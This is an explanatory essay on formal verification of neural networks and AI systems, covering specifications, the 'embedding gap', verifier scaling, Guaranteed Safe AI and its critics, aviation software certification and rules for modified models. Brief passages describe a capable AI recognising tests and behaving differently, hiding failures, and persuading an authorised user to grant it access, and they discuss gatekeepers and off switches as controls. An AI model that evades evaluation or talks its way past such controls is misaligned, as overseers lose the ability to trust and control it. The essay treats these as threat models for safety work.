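| Specification | Exact for some small controllers, missing for most uses of language and image models |
| Source code | None. The training data and objective influence the weights but do not define what they should compute |
| Compiler with a semantic preservation theorem | None. Training improves a score, with no theorem connecting the result to anyone's intention |
| Binary | The weights and the network's architecture |
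| Instruction set architecture | Definitions of each operation, often informal |

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the common view of neural networks as programs that emerge from data, without anyone directing how they compute. The weights therefore resemble a binary for which no source code ever existed. A simple network is in some ways easier to analyse than a binary, because its weights define every multiplication and addition, and it has no pointers or endless loops. But it lacks useful structure. Programmers divide software into functions with separate purposes, so people can prove each function correct against its own specification. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) point out in *Vehicle* that this modular reasoning suits neural networks badly, because their parts have no such separate meanings.

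Training can take a specification into account. For example, if a score must not exceed 1,500, the training software can add a penalty of max(0, score − 1,500). This makes the network more likely to meet the requirement at the sampled inputs, but it may still violate the requirement at inputs between them. Vehicle, a language and tool for specifying networks, generates such penalties automatically. Daggitt and colleagues say that guaranteeing that this training produces a network that meets the specification is still an open problem.

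A proof has to be about the finished weights, and it does not carry over if someone retrains them. The tool Vehicle records a hash (a short fingerprint) of the network file, and the proof assistant Agda rejects the proof if the file has changed.

Sometimes a proof about an old network could be transferred to a new one instead of redone. Suppose the old network's score never exceeds 1,400, and the new network's score differs from it by at most 50 for every permitted input. Then the new score never exceeds 1,450, which is within the limit of 1,500. This resembles translation validation, with the old network in place of the source code. In *The CAISAR Platform*, Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) specified such a bound, requiring two networks' outputs to differ by at most 0.125, but every verifier they tried ran out of time.

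### What an aircraft-advisory network must do

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its neural networks are the oldest benchmark in this field. Each network receives five numbers: the distance to another aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

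Property 1 covers an intruder that is far away and much slower. With distances in feet and speeds in feet per second, it requires that for every input,

distance ≥ 55,947.691 and own speed ≥ 1,145 and intruder speed ≤ 60 ⇒ score for "clear of conflict" ≤ 1,500.

This has the same form as a precondition and postcondition for ordinary code, and it covers infinitely many inputs. It is weaker than it may seem, because the system could order an unnecessary turn without violating the property, for example if "clear of conflict" scored 1,400 and "strong left" scored 1,000. Property 3 constrains the advisory itself, requiring that the network not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

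Engineers could write these properties because each input is a physical measurement and each output has a fixed meaning. There is no comparable way to state that a chatbot must be harmless. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) explains several obstacles. Whether advice causes harm depends on facts outside the text, such as who follows it and in what circumstances. One could instead require the model never to give advice it believes to be harmful, but that needs a reliable way to read beliefs from its weights. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A requirement never to lie runs into similar problems.

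A measurable substitute for a safety property is easier to specify, but it can fail when a model is trained to satisfy it. For example, a model trained not to use a list of dangerous phrases might give the same advice in other words.

The precondition is also difficult to state. A specification should cover the inputs a network will meet in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that this set usually has no precise definition. For images, researchers usually approximate the set with small regions around known examples, which is one reason so much work concerns robustness.

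### The embedding gap

Even a well-specified network is only part of a larger program. Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about the network with proofs about the program around it.

Let f be the network, e the code that prepares its input, u the code that interprets its output, and s the rest of the program. A proof about the whole system then needs three lemmas:

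1. **Network:** f has some property N.
2. **Link:** for any network g with property N, the combination of e, g and u has property C, which is stated in real-world units.
3. **System:** if the program s uses any component with property C, the whole system meets its requirement.

Their example is a simulated car on a straight road that extends 3 metres either side of its centre line. At each time step, the side wind changes by at most 1 unit, and the position sensor is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. The network receives the current reading x and the previous reading y, and returns a change in sideways velocity, c. Property C requires that whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

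|c + 2x − y| < 1.25.

This is enough to keep the car on the road. In the model, the next position equals twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus c and the change in wind. Using sensor readings in place of true positions adds an error of at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The next position is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre. The same argument applies at every step, so it covers a journey of any length.

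The network does not receive metres, however. The preparation code converts each reading x to (x + 4) / 8, so the verifier checks inputs between 0.09375 and 0.90625. Suppose the deployed program used (x + 5) / 10 instead:

1. Both readings are 2.5 metres, so the network receives 0.75 twice. In the proof, 0.75 stands for 2 metres.
2. The network returns −0.8. The network lemma allows this, because −0.8 + 2 × 2 − 2 = 1.2.
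3. For the real readings, the sum is −0.8 + 2 × 2.5 − 2.5 = 1.7, which breaks property C.
4. With the worst sensor errors and wind, the car's next position is 1.7 + 0.75 + 1 = 3.45 metres from the centre, which is off the road.

The network lemma is still true, and every input is within the range it covers. The link fails because the proof and the program use different preparation code.

Vehicle addresses this by having users write the requirement in metres and include the conversion in the specification. It then produces the queries for the verifier and exports the result to Agda, where Daggitt and colleagues proved the system lemma. *Vancomycert* (2026) uses Vehicle similarly for a drug-dosing network, stating the requirements in terms of realistic patient data and exporting the result to Rocq. These methods make the assumed conversion visible, but someone still has to check that the deployed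 program uses the same one. Vehicle's hash covers the network and data files, not that program's code. The Agda proof also relies on Vehicle's report that the verifier succeeded.

Including the conversion can make verification harder. Alberti and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu properties, first with converted inputs and then in the original units with the conversion added to the network. The verifier PyRAT proved six properties in the first form but only two in the second, and ran out of time on the others. The Python version of another verifier, Marabou, reported false counterexamples to three properties that it had proved in the first form, which shows that a tool can mishandle a network after a change that should not affect the answer.

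The theorem about the car also applies only to the model. It would not cover a real car whose tyres slipped, or one hit by a gust stronger than the assumed limit.

### How far verification scales

Complete verifiers can in principle settle every property, but verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the time needed can grow very quickly with network size. The ACAS Xu networks have only 300 hidden neurons each. In Alberti and colleagues' tests with converted inputs, the verifier nnenum proved eight of the ten properties and found counterexamples to the other two, checking each property on one network. Nine of the ten took seven seconds or less.

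Daggitt and colleagues report that specialised verifiers can handle networks with up to millions of neurons. That figure includes methods based on approximate bounds, so it does not show that complete verification works at that size. Proofs done entirely inside a proof assistant have covered only networks with a few hundred neurons, or a few thousand weights.

The specialised tools are large programs that users have to trust, so Marabou can produce a proof for a separate program to check. Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have written another in the proof assistant Imandra, which uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly.

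Incomplete certificates scale to much larger models because they can leave some cases undecided. Murray cites recent work that applies Lipschitz certificates to models with billions of parameters. Rounding aside, each certificate covers only small changes to one input, so it is a much narrower result than an ACAS Xu property, which covers a whole region of possible encounters.

Statistical bounds can cover a model of any size, because testers only have to run it. If a system fails independently on a fraction p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n tests is

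(1 − p)ⁿ.

A system with a failure rate of three per million has about a 5% chance of passing a million tests without a failure. A million tests without a failure therefore give 95% confidence that the rate is below three per million. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without needing help, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is far from certain, since a car with exactly that rate would still have about a 37% chance of covering the distance without help.

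A statistical bound also holds only if use resembles the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues note that other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. If an attacker looks for the rare inputs that fail, the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger. If a proof over all permitted inputs can be found, it covers those cases too.

### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

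Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts produce its behaviour. Explanations from this field can make proofs about a network shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used them to prove lower limits on the accuracy of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each transformer's task was to return the largest of several numbers.

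*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method. Researchers write a program V that takes the weights θ and an explanation E. It returns a number b, with a proof that

accuracy ≥ b.

A poor explanation should make b too low to be useful, but it must never make the statement false.

The simplest proof runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring an explanation of how the network works. If the input is four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and each additional number makes the proof 64 times as long.

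Suppose researchers find that the network attends to the largest number and copies it. A shorter proof could compare how strongly the network attends to each of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 pairs of numbers, then check the copying. The proof must also allow for everything in the weights that this explanation leaves out.

A shorter proof can lose accuracy because it allows for the worst case of each unexplained effect. Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points before four such effects are included, each of which can change the lead by up to 1.5. For a particular input they might mostly cancel, changing the lead by only 0.5. A proof that calculates their combined effect for that input will show that the answer is right. A shorter proof covers many inputs at once by bounding each effect separately, so it has to allow for a change of 6 and can't count that input as correct.

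"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" found preliminary evidence that a better understanding of how a model works allows shorter proofs of its performance. An explanation of the model could also be graded by how tight a performance bound it produced. The main obstacle was the build-up of small errors with no pattern that a proof could exploit. The paper studied only single-layer, attention-only transformers on an artificial task, and one part of the proof remained hard to shorten.

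Even a high lower bound on accuracy may be the wrong kind of result for safety. A network proved to be right on at least 99% of inputs could still fail on up to 1% of them, and those may include the most dangerous ones.

Another possibility is to replace the network with a verified program extracted from it. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark described what he called a toy example, in which a system studied a network trained to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm the network had learned. The researchers then used Dafny, a verification language, to prove that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly. The proof is about the extracted program, so users get its guarantee only if they run that program instead of the network.

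### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a way to get guarantees without explaining the weights. Guaranteed safe AI, their name for a family of approaches, has three parts:

- **World model:** a mathematical description of how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- **Safety specification:** a formal statement of which effects are acceptable.
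- **Verifier:** a tool that proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a limit on probability. For an action a and a world model W, the verifier might prove that

P(unacceptable outcome | a, W) ≤ 0.001.

In one version, the AI system proposes an action and a "gatekeeper" allows it only if the verifier succeeds. The system can therefore be an uninterpretable network. As in translation validation, the proof covers each output instead of the program that produced it, so retraining the network does not invalidate the method.

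Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in powerful systems, because testers can miss rare failures and deliberately hidden ones. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently. An explicit world model and specification would let regulators and the public examine the assumptions. Developers could also reuse much of the work for later AI systems, which would make safety cheaper.

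In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues, much as Fetzer does, that proofs cannot cover physical systems. For example, engineers used a verification tool to check the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software for internal faults, but no proof covered the landing itself. In one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounted for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would have left the other 80%.

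Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest verifying that a DNA sequence carries a low risk of harmful use. But in 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The measurements needed to build such a model are also missing. Mapping about a millionth of a human brain took Google researchers years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

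Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model might include only the limit that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If that limit holds, a proof that depends only on it is valid for the real system, and nobody needs to know the exact temperature or the position of every molecule. The aim is a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more, as SLAM's simplified programs do.

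Other replies concern what the guarantees would cover. In a comment on Dickson's post, Martinez Suñe points out that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero. Another reader objects that Dickson attacks a more ambitious goal than the paper's. The paper's goals include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens. Achieving this does not require simulating a human body, but it would not stop someone from making a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

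The hard part is finding a model that is both sound and useful. A model that allows anything to happen is sound, but no one can prove an action safe with it. SLAM could derive its simplified programs from source code, which doesn't exist for a person or an economy. One reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, which a guarantee against manipulation would seem to need. I don't see an answer in the replies.

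Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if an AI system can plan well enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a guarantee has to cover every action the gatekeeper allows, whereas a dangerous plan has to work only once. The system's own world model could also be accurate without people being able to inspect it.

They also suggest monitoring the system in use and switching to a trusted backup if the world stops matching the model. The guarantee weakens as it covers more steps. If the model has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe stays safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For 1,000 steps, that minimum falls to about 37%. Ammann therefore suggests verifying only that the backup could still recover the situation over the next few steps. This is a sensible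 design for a power grid or an aircraft, where engineers can measure the important quantities and define a safe state. It helps much less with harmful information, because switching to a backup doesn't remove what people have already learned.

### Verified software around the model

Some safety requirements are easier to state for a whole system than for the network inside it. Engineers can specify how far a car must stay from obstacles, but nobody has a complete formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying simpler protections, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips with a remote off switch.

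Such protections are ordinary software and hardware, so proofs about them can draw on source code and established methods. These proofs have the usual weaknesses at the verification boundary, and they do not cover the model's own behaviour. A verified login system can keep a model out of a computer, but it does not prevent the model from persuading an authorised user to let it in.

Critics are more favourable to this part of the agenda. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the proposed biological models are far beyond current science, but he broadly supports using AI to develop verified software. He adds that this is no substitute for AI safety work, and that building only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. A reader of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* agreed with most of the criticism but also thought the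 plan's work on improving software security was worth keeping.

The main public programme based on these ideas has moved in the same direction. Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally aimed to show that frontier AI could be useful in critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers.

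In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that ARIA had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work because frontier models were improving faster than expected and would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems such as power grids.

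Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that ARIA has moved £18 million from training AI models to tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. The thesis describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

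ARIA is still pursuing work on neural networks and physical systems. For example, it is funding research in which AI would find certificates for neural controllers and a small trusted program would check them. The thesis also lists a problem with relying on another organisation's proof: the recipient needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

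## How certification and safety cases count the gap

Aircraft certification has detailed rules for when evidence about source code also counts for the binary on board. The main standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. The US regulator's circular, the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), recognises it as an acceptable way to show compliance, though not the only one. DO-178C assigns software to levels by how serious a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could cause a catastrophe, such as the loss of the aircraft.

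### Object code at Level A

Under DO-178C, engineers derive tests from written requirements, run them on the executable, and measure how much of the program the tests exercised. They can usually measure this on the source code. At Level A, they must also find any instructions that do not correspond to a source statement and verify those separately.

Suppose a program for a 32-bit processor contains the statement q = a / b, where a and b are 64-bit integers. If the processor has no instruction for this division, the compiler inserts a call to a library routine, which may have different branches for small and large numbers. A single test with small numbers exercises the whole source statement but leaves much of the routine untested.

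The comparison in LDRA's *Object Code Verification and Objective A7-9* shows that the older DO-178B mentioned only compiler-generated code. The newer wording, which Rapita Systems quotes, also covers code from a "linker, or other means".

This rule does not cover ordinary statements that the compiler translates wrongly. The GCC bug that made 1 greater than 255 affected code that came directly from a source statement. DO-178C relies mainly on tests of the executable to find such errors, and it does not require a certified compiler. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group for these standards, many Level A projects have used GCC successfully. A compiler becomes acceptable for a product once that product has met all its verification objectives, but only for that product.

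### When a proof can replace a test

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows proofs to replace some tests. Members of the group that drafted it set out the main conditions in 2010. According to Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, engineers must:

- use a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify the claim that the method is sound
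- describe and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can produce
- check that each formal requirement is at least as strict as the informal one it represents
- show that properties proved about the source code still hold for the object code

Engineers also need a substitute for measuring test coverage when they replace tests with proof. Low test coverage can reveal a missing requirement or code that should not be there, but a proof covers every input, so counting the lines it exercised would be meaningless. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) describes four replacement activities: verifying each requirement completely, checking that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, looking for unintended data flows, and searching for code that no requirement calls for. For example, if one requirement covers altitudes below 10,000 feet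 and another covers altitudes above it, the second activity should reveal that neither covers exactly 10,000 feet. However, no formal method can detect every missing requirement.

Airbus has used proofs in place of some tests of individual C functions on the A400M, A380 and A350. Engineers still analyse the compiler's output and test the integrated software, because the high-level requirements are informal and some properties depend on timing and hardware. Moy, Ledinot and their co-authors, who include an Airbus engineer, report that the proofs and these remaining checks together take less effort than testing each function.

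In a later Airbus process, one tool checks assumptions that another tool's proofs rely on. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes using the analyser FLUCTUAT to prove that rounding errors are small enough for proofs about floating-point code to use real numbers. Murray's rounding term addresses the same problem for neural networks. Airbus could prove about 90% of the implementation one function at a time, and about 90% of those proofs were automatic once engineers had supplied the facts needed for loops.

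Proofs do not remove the need to run the program. Brown and colleagues write that testing will always remain mandatory and will be the main way to verify the executable.

### Qualifying the tools

A separate standard, DO-330, covers the tools themselves. Engineers must qualify a tool if they use it to eliminate, reduce or automate a required activity and do not verify its output. The effort depends on what a fault in the tool could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification* gives these requirements for Level A software, where TQL-1 is the most demanding:

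| Possible effect of a fault in the tool | Qualification level |
|---|---|
| The tool inserts an error into the airborne software | TQL-1 |
| The tool misses an error, and engineers have used its result to justify omitting other checks | TQL-4 |
| The tool misses an error in the activity it automates | TQL-5 |

A compiler can insert errors, so claiming certification credit for one at Level A takes a lot of work. Moy and Ledinot note that, for this reason, companies rarely qualify compilers and check their output instead. The same reasoning supports qualifying a small proof checker rather than a large verifier. In a NASA project, Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated having a model checker produce a certificate for each result, so that engineers could qualify the program that checks the certificates instead of the model checker.

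### CompCert in an emergency generator

MTU, a German engine maker, used the CompCert compiler for the software that controls diesel generators at nuclear power plants. These generators power the reactor's control and cooling systems if the electrical grid fails. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018) describes how MTU qualified the compiler under IEC 60880, a nuclear software standard. The paper's authors include the compiler's developers, its vendor AbsInt and MTU engineers.

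CompCert's theorem covers only the middle of the path from source file to executable, so MTU used different evidence for each stage:

| Stage | Tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the source text | GCC | A test suite covering the features that MTU's coding rules allow |
| Compiling C to assembly | CompCert | The correctness proof, plus a public test suite for unproved parts |
| Assembling and linking | GCC | Previous use, the test suite, and a comparison of each executable with CompCert's assembly code |

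MTU used the static analyser Astrée to rule out undefined behaviour. MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex, the tool that compares the executable with the assembly code.

CompCert's proof counted as evidence for the compiler's translation, including its optimisations. MTU had previously switched optimisation off to reduce the risk of compiler errors. With CompCert it switched optimisation on, and the estimated worst-case processor load fell by about 28%. MTU still tested the integrated software extensively on the target hardware in a simulator, as required before running it on a real engine. Together, the simulator and engine tests had to cover every functional requirement.

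The 2026 qualification for the ATR 42 and 72 went further, because it earned credit under the aviation standards. According to AbsInt's announcement, published as Aerospace Innovations' *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation*, CompCert supports the DO-333 objective of showing that properties of the source code still hold for the object code. Formal verification of the source can then replace some tests of the object code against low-level requirements. Brahmi and colleagues had named this computer as a future application of the Airbus process, which keeps integration testing, so the credit is unlikely to have removed tests of the complete software.

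### Why testing cannot reach very low failure rates

These standards do not assign a failure rate to software, but regulators set numerical targets for aircraft systems and expect catastrophic failures to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that nobody can demonstrate by testing that a system's failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. The calculation is the same as for failure-free tests of a neural network. If the failure rate is constant, 95% confidence that it is below that limit requires about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still require 34 failure-free years, and the tests would have to resemble real flights.

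Running several different versions of the software does not avoid the problem. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will rarely fail together. But programmers tend to find the same cases difficult, so the failures may not be independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that confirming independence at this level would itself take an impractical amount of testing.

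### The probability of perfection

A proof can support a different kind of claim, that the system probably has no relevant faults at all. Consider a system that acts only when needed, such as one that shuts down a reactor. Call it perfect if no design fault will ever make it fail in use. This depends on what people really need from it, so a program that correctly implements a wrong specification is not perfect. The chance of failure on one demand is

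P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

If the chance of imperfection is 1%, and an imperfect system would fail on one demand in 1,000, the result is one in 100,000.

An ordinary system known to fail once in 100,000 demands has the same chance of failing on any one demand as the possibly perfect system. Over 100,000 demands, the ordinary system has a 63% chance of failing at least once, while the possibly perfect system's chance never exceeds 1%, however many demands it faces. This makes a claim of probable perfection especially valuable for systems in long use.

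To estimate the chance of imperfection, an assessor can start with the proof's assumptions. Suppose there are five, such as "the specification is right" and "the processor model is accurate", and each has a 1% chance of being false. Then

P(at least one is false) ≤ 5 × 1% = 5%.

The exact figure depends on how the assumptions are related. It is 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵) if they are independent, and 1% if they are all true or all false together. A false assumption may not cause a failure, so 5% is a cautious estimate of the chance of imperfection, provided the list is complete.

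### Two channels, one possibly perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) applies this idea to a system with a backup. Channel A is conventional software that probably contains faults. Channel B is simple enough, and its developers have analysed it thoroughly enough, that it may be perfect. Either channel alone can bring the system to a safe state.

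Let p be the chance that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q the chance that B is imperfect. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p × q.

Multiplying p and q is valid because B's design is already fixed when the demand arrives. If p and q are known, learning that A has failed on this demand does not change the chance that B's design contains a fault, so there is no need to assume that the two channels fail independently.

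Suppose p is one in 1,000 and q is 1%. Over 100,000 demands, A will fail about 100 times. In the worst case, an imperfect B fails on exactly those demands. B then has a 1% chance of failing on all 100 and a 99% chance of failing on none, so the system fails on average once in 100,000 demands. If the assessor raises q to 5%, as in the example with five assumptions, the limit rises to one in 20,000.

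In practice, assessors do not know p and q exactly, and their doubts about the two may be connected. A misunderstood requirement could affect both channels, for example. Under some further assumptions, Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a third number, c, which is the chance that a shared problem makes both channels certain to fail. The limit becomes

c + (1 − c) × p × q,

where p and q are now the assessor's average estimates if there is no shared problem. With c at one in 10,000, the result is about 0.00011, or 11 times the original figure. Reducing the chance of a shared misunderstanding would then help far more than improving B's proof.

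The product p × q also covers only failures to act. If B can shut the system down unnecessarily and this is dangerous, as it could be on an aircraft, the assessor must count that risk separately. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues relax the requirement of perfection to "quasi-perfection", which allows a failure rate so low that it makes almost no practical difference.

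### Where the probabilities come from

Many of these numbers are guesses. Testers can estimate p by running A on realistic demands, but they cannot directly observe the chance that B is imperfect. An assessor has to judge it from the quality of the proof, the evidence for its assumptions and the short history of similar systems. seL4's verified code has a good record, but seL4 is only one kernel, and the assumptions behind its proof have failed several times.

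Failure-free tests can improve the estimate, but only for faults that would show up often. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% chance that B is imperfect. Bayes' rule gives the chance that remains after B passes every test:

| How often B fails if imperfect | After 1,000 tests | After 5,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 demand in 1,000 | 3.9% | 0.07% |
| 1 demand in 1,000,000 | 9.99% | 9.96% |

Testing removes almost all doubt about the more frequent fault but hardly affects doubt about the rarer one. The assessor also had to choose the initial 10%.

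A rough estimate can still support a decision if every plausible value leads to the same conclusion. Suppose A fails once in 1,000 demands and assessors agree only that B's chance of imperfection is between 1% and 10%. The two-channel limit is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000. That whole range meets a target of one in 5,000, but whether the system meets a target of one in 50,000 depends on a guess about B. I think such calculations are more useful for comparing designs and finding the weakest assumption than for claiming that a system meets a target of one in a billion.

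### Trained models and inference models in aviation

The European aviation regulator, EASA, distinguishes between the trained model and the inference model in its guidance for machine learning. The inference model is the trained model after engineers have converted it to run on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance has separate steps for implementing the trained model and verifying the inference model. Applicants must check that conversion and optimisation have not degraded the properties they established earlier, and must evaluate the inference model itself.

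This resembles DO-333's requirement to show that properties of source code still hold for object code. The evidence is usually weaker, though, because the tools that convert networks have no equivalent of CompCert's theorem. Repeating a set of tests can show that accuracy has not fallen much, but not that a robustness proof still holds for every input.

EASA is turning its guidance into formal rules and published its first proposal in November 2025. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation and plans for a second proposal in 2026. EASA's 2026 summary of its approach also lists configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use.

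Industry is writing a more detailed standard, which the US-based SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324. The joint committee began work in 2019. Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products’ development and certification* reports that the committee released the seventh draft for public comment. The committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026, but whether the committee met it is unconfirmed. EUROCAE's *WG-114* gives a target of June 2027 for the standard's supporting information.

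The stricter version of ONNX for safety-related systems is also unfinished. *SONNX*, a 2026 talk at the DATE conference, presented the working group's initial results. Critical Software, the engineering company behind *Dependable AI*, is part of the group and is writing the exact definitions of individual operations that ONNX lacks.

### When a deployed model differs from the evaluated one

Outside aviation, a change usually triggers new duties only if it is large enough. Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a provider will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment did not anticipate and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose.

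California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also explain how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

Developers use similar tests in their own frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also covers changes in deployment, such as releasing the weights, that mean earlier safety reports no longer reasonably apply.

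These provisions could miss many of the differences that matter to a proof. A developer might quantise a model or change its serving software, judge the effect minor and skip a new safety evaluation. The compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 was an accident, so a rule about intentional modifications would not have covered it. EASA's approach handles such cases better, because engineers have to verify the converted model even if they believe the conversion changed nothing important.

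Developers of language models could apply the same principle by running safety evaluations through the public service. They could also record the number format, the software versions, any hidden instructions and a hash of the weights with each result. Auditors could then tell which version a safety claim was about, and regular retests might detect accidental changes.
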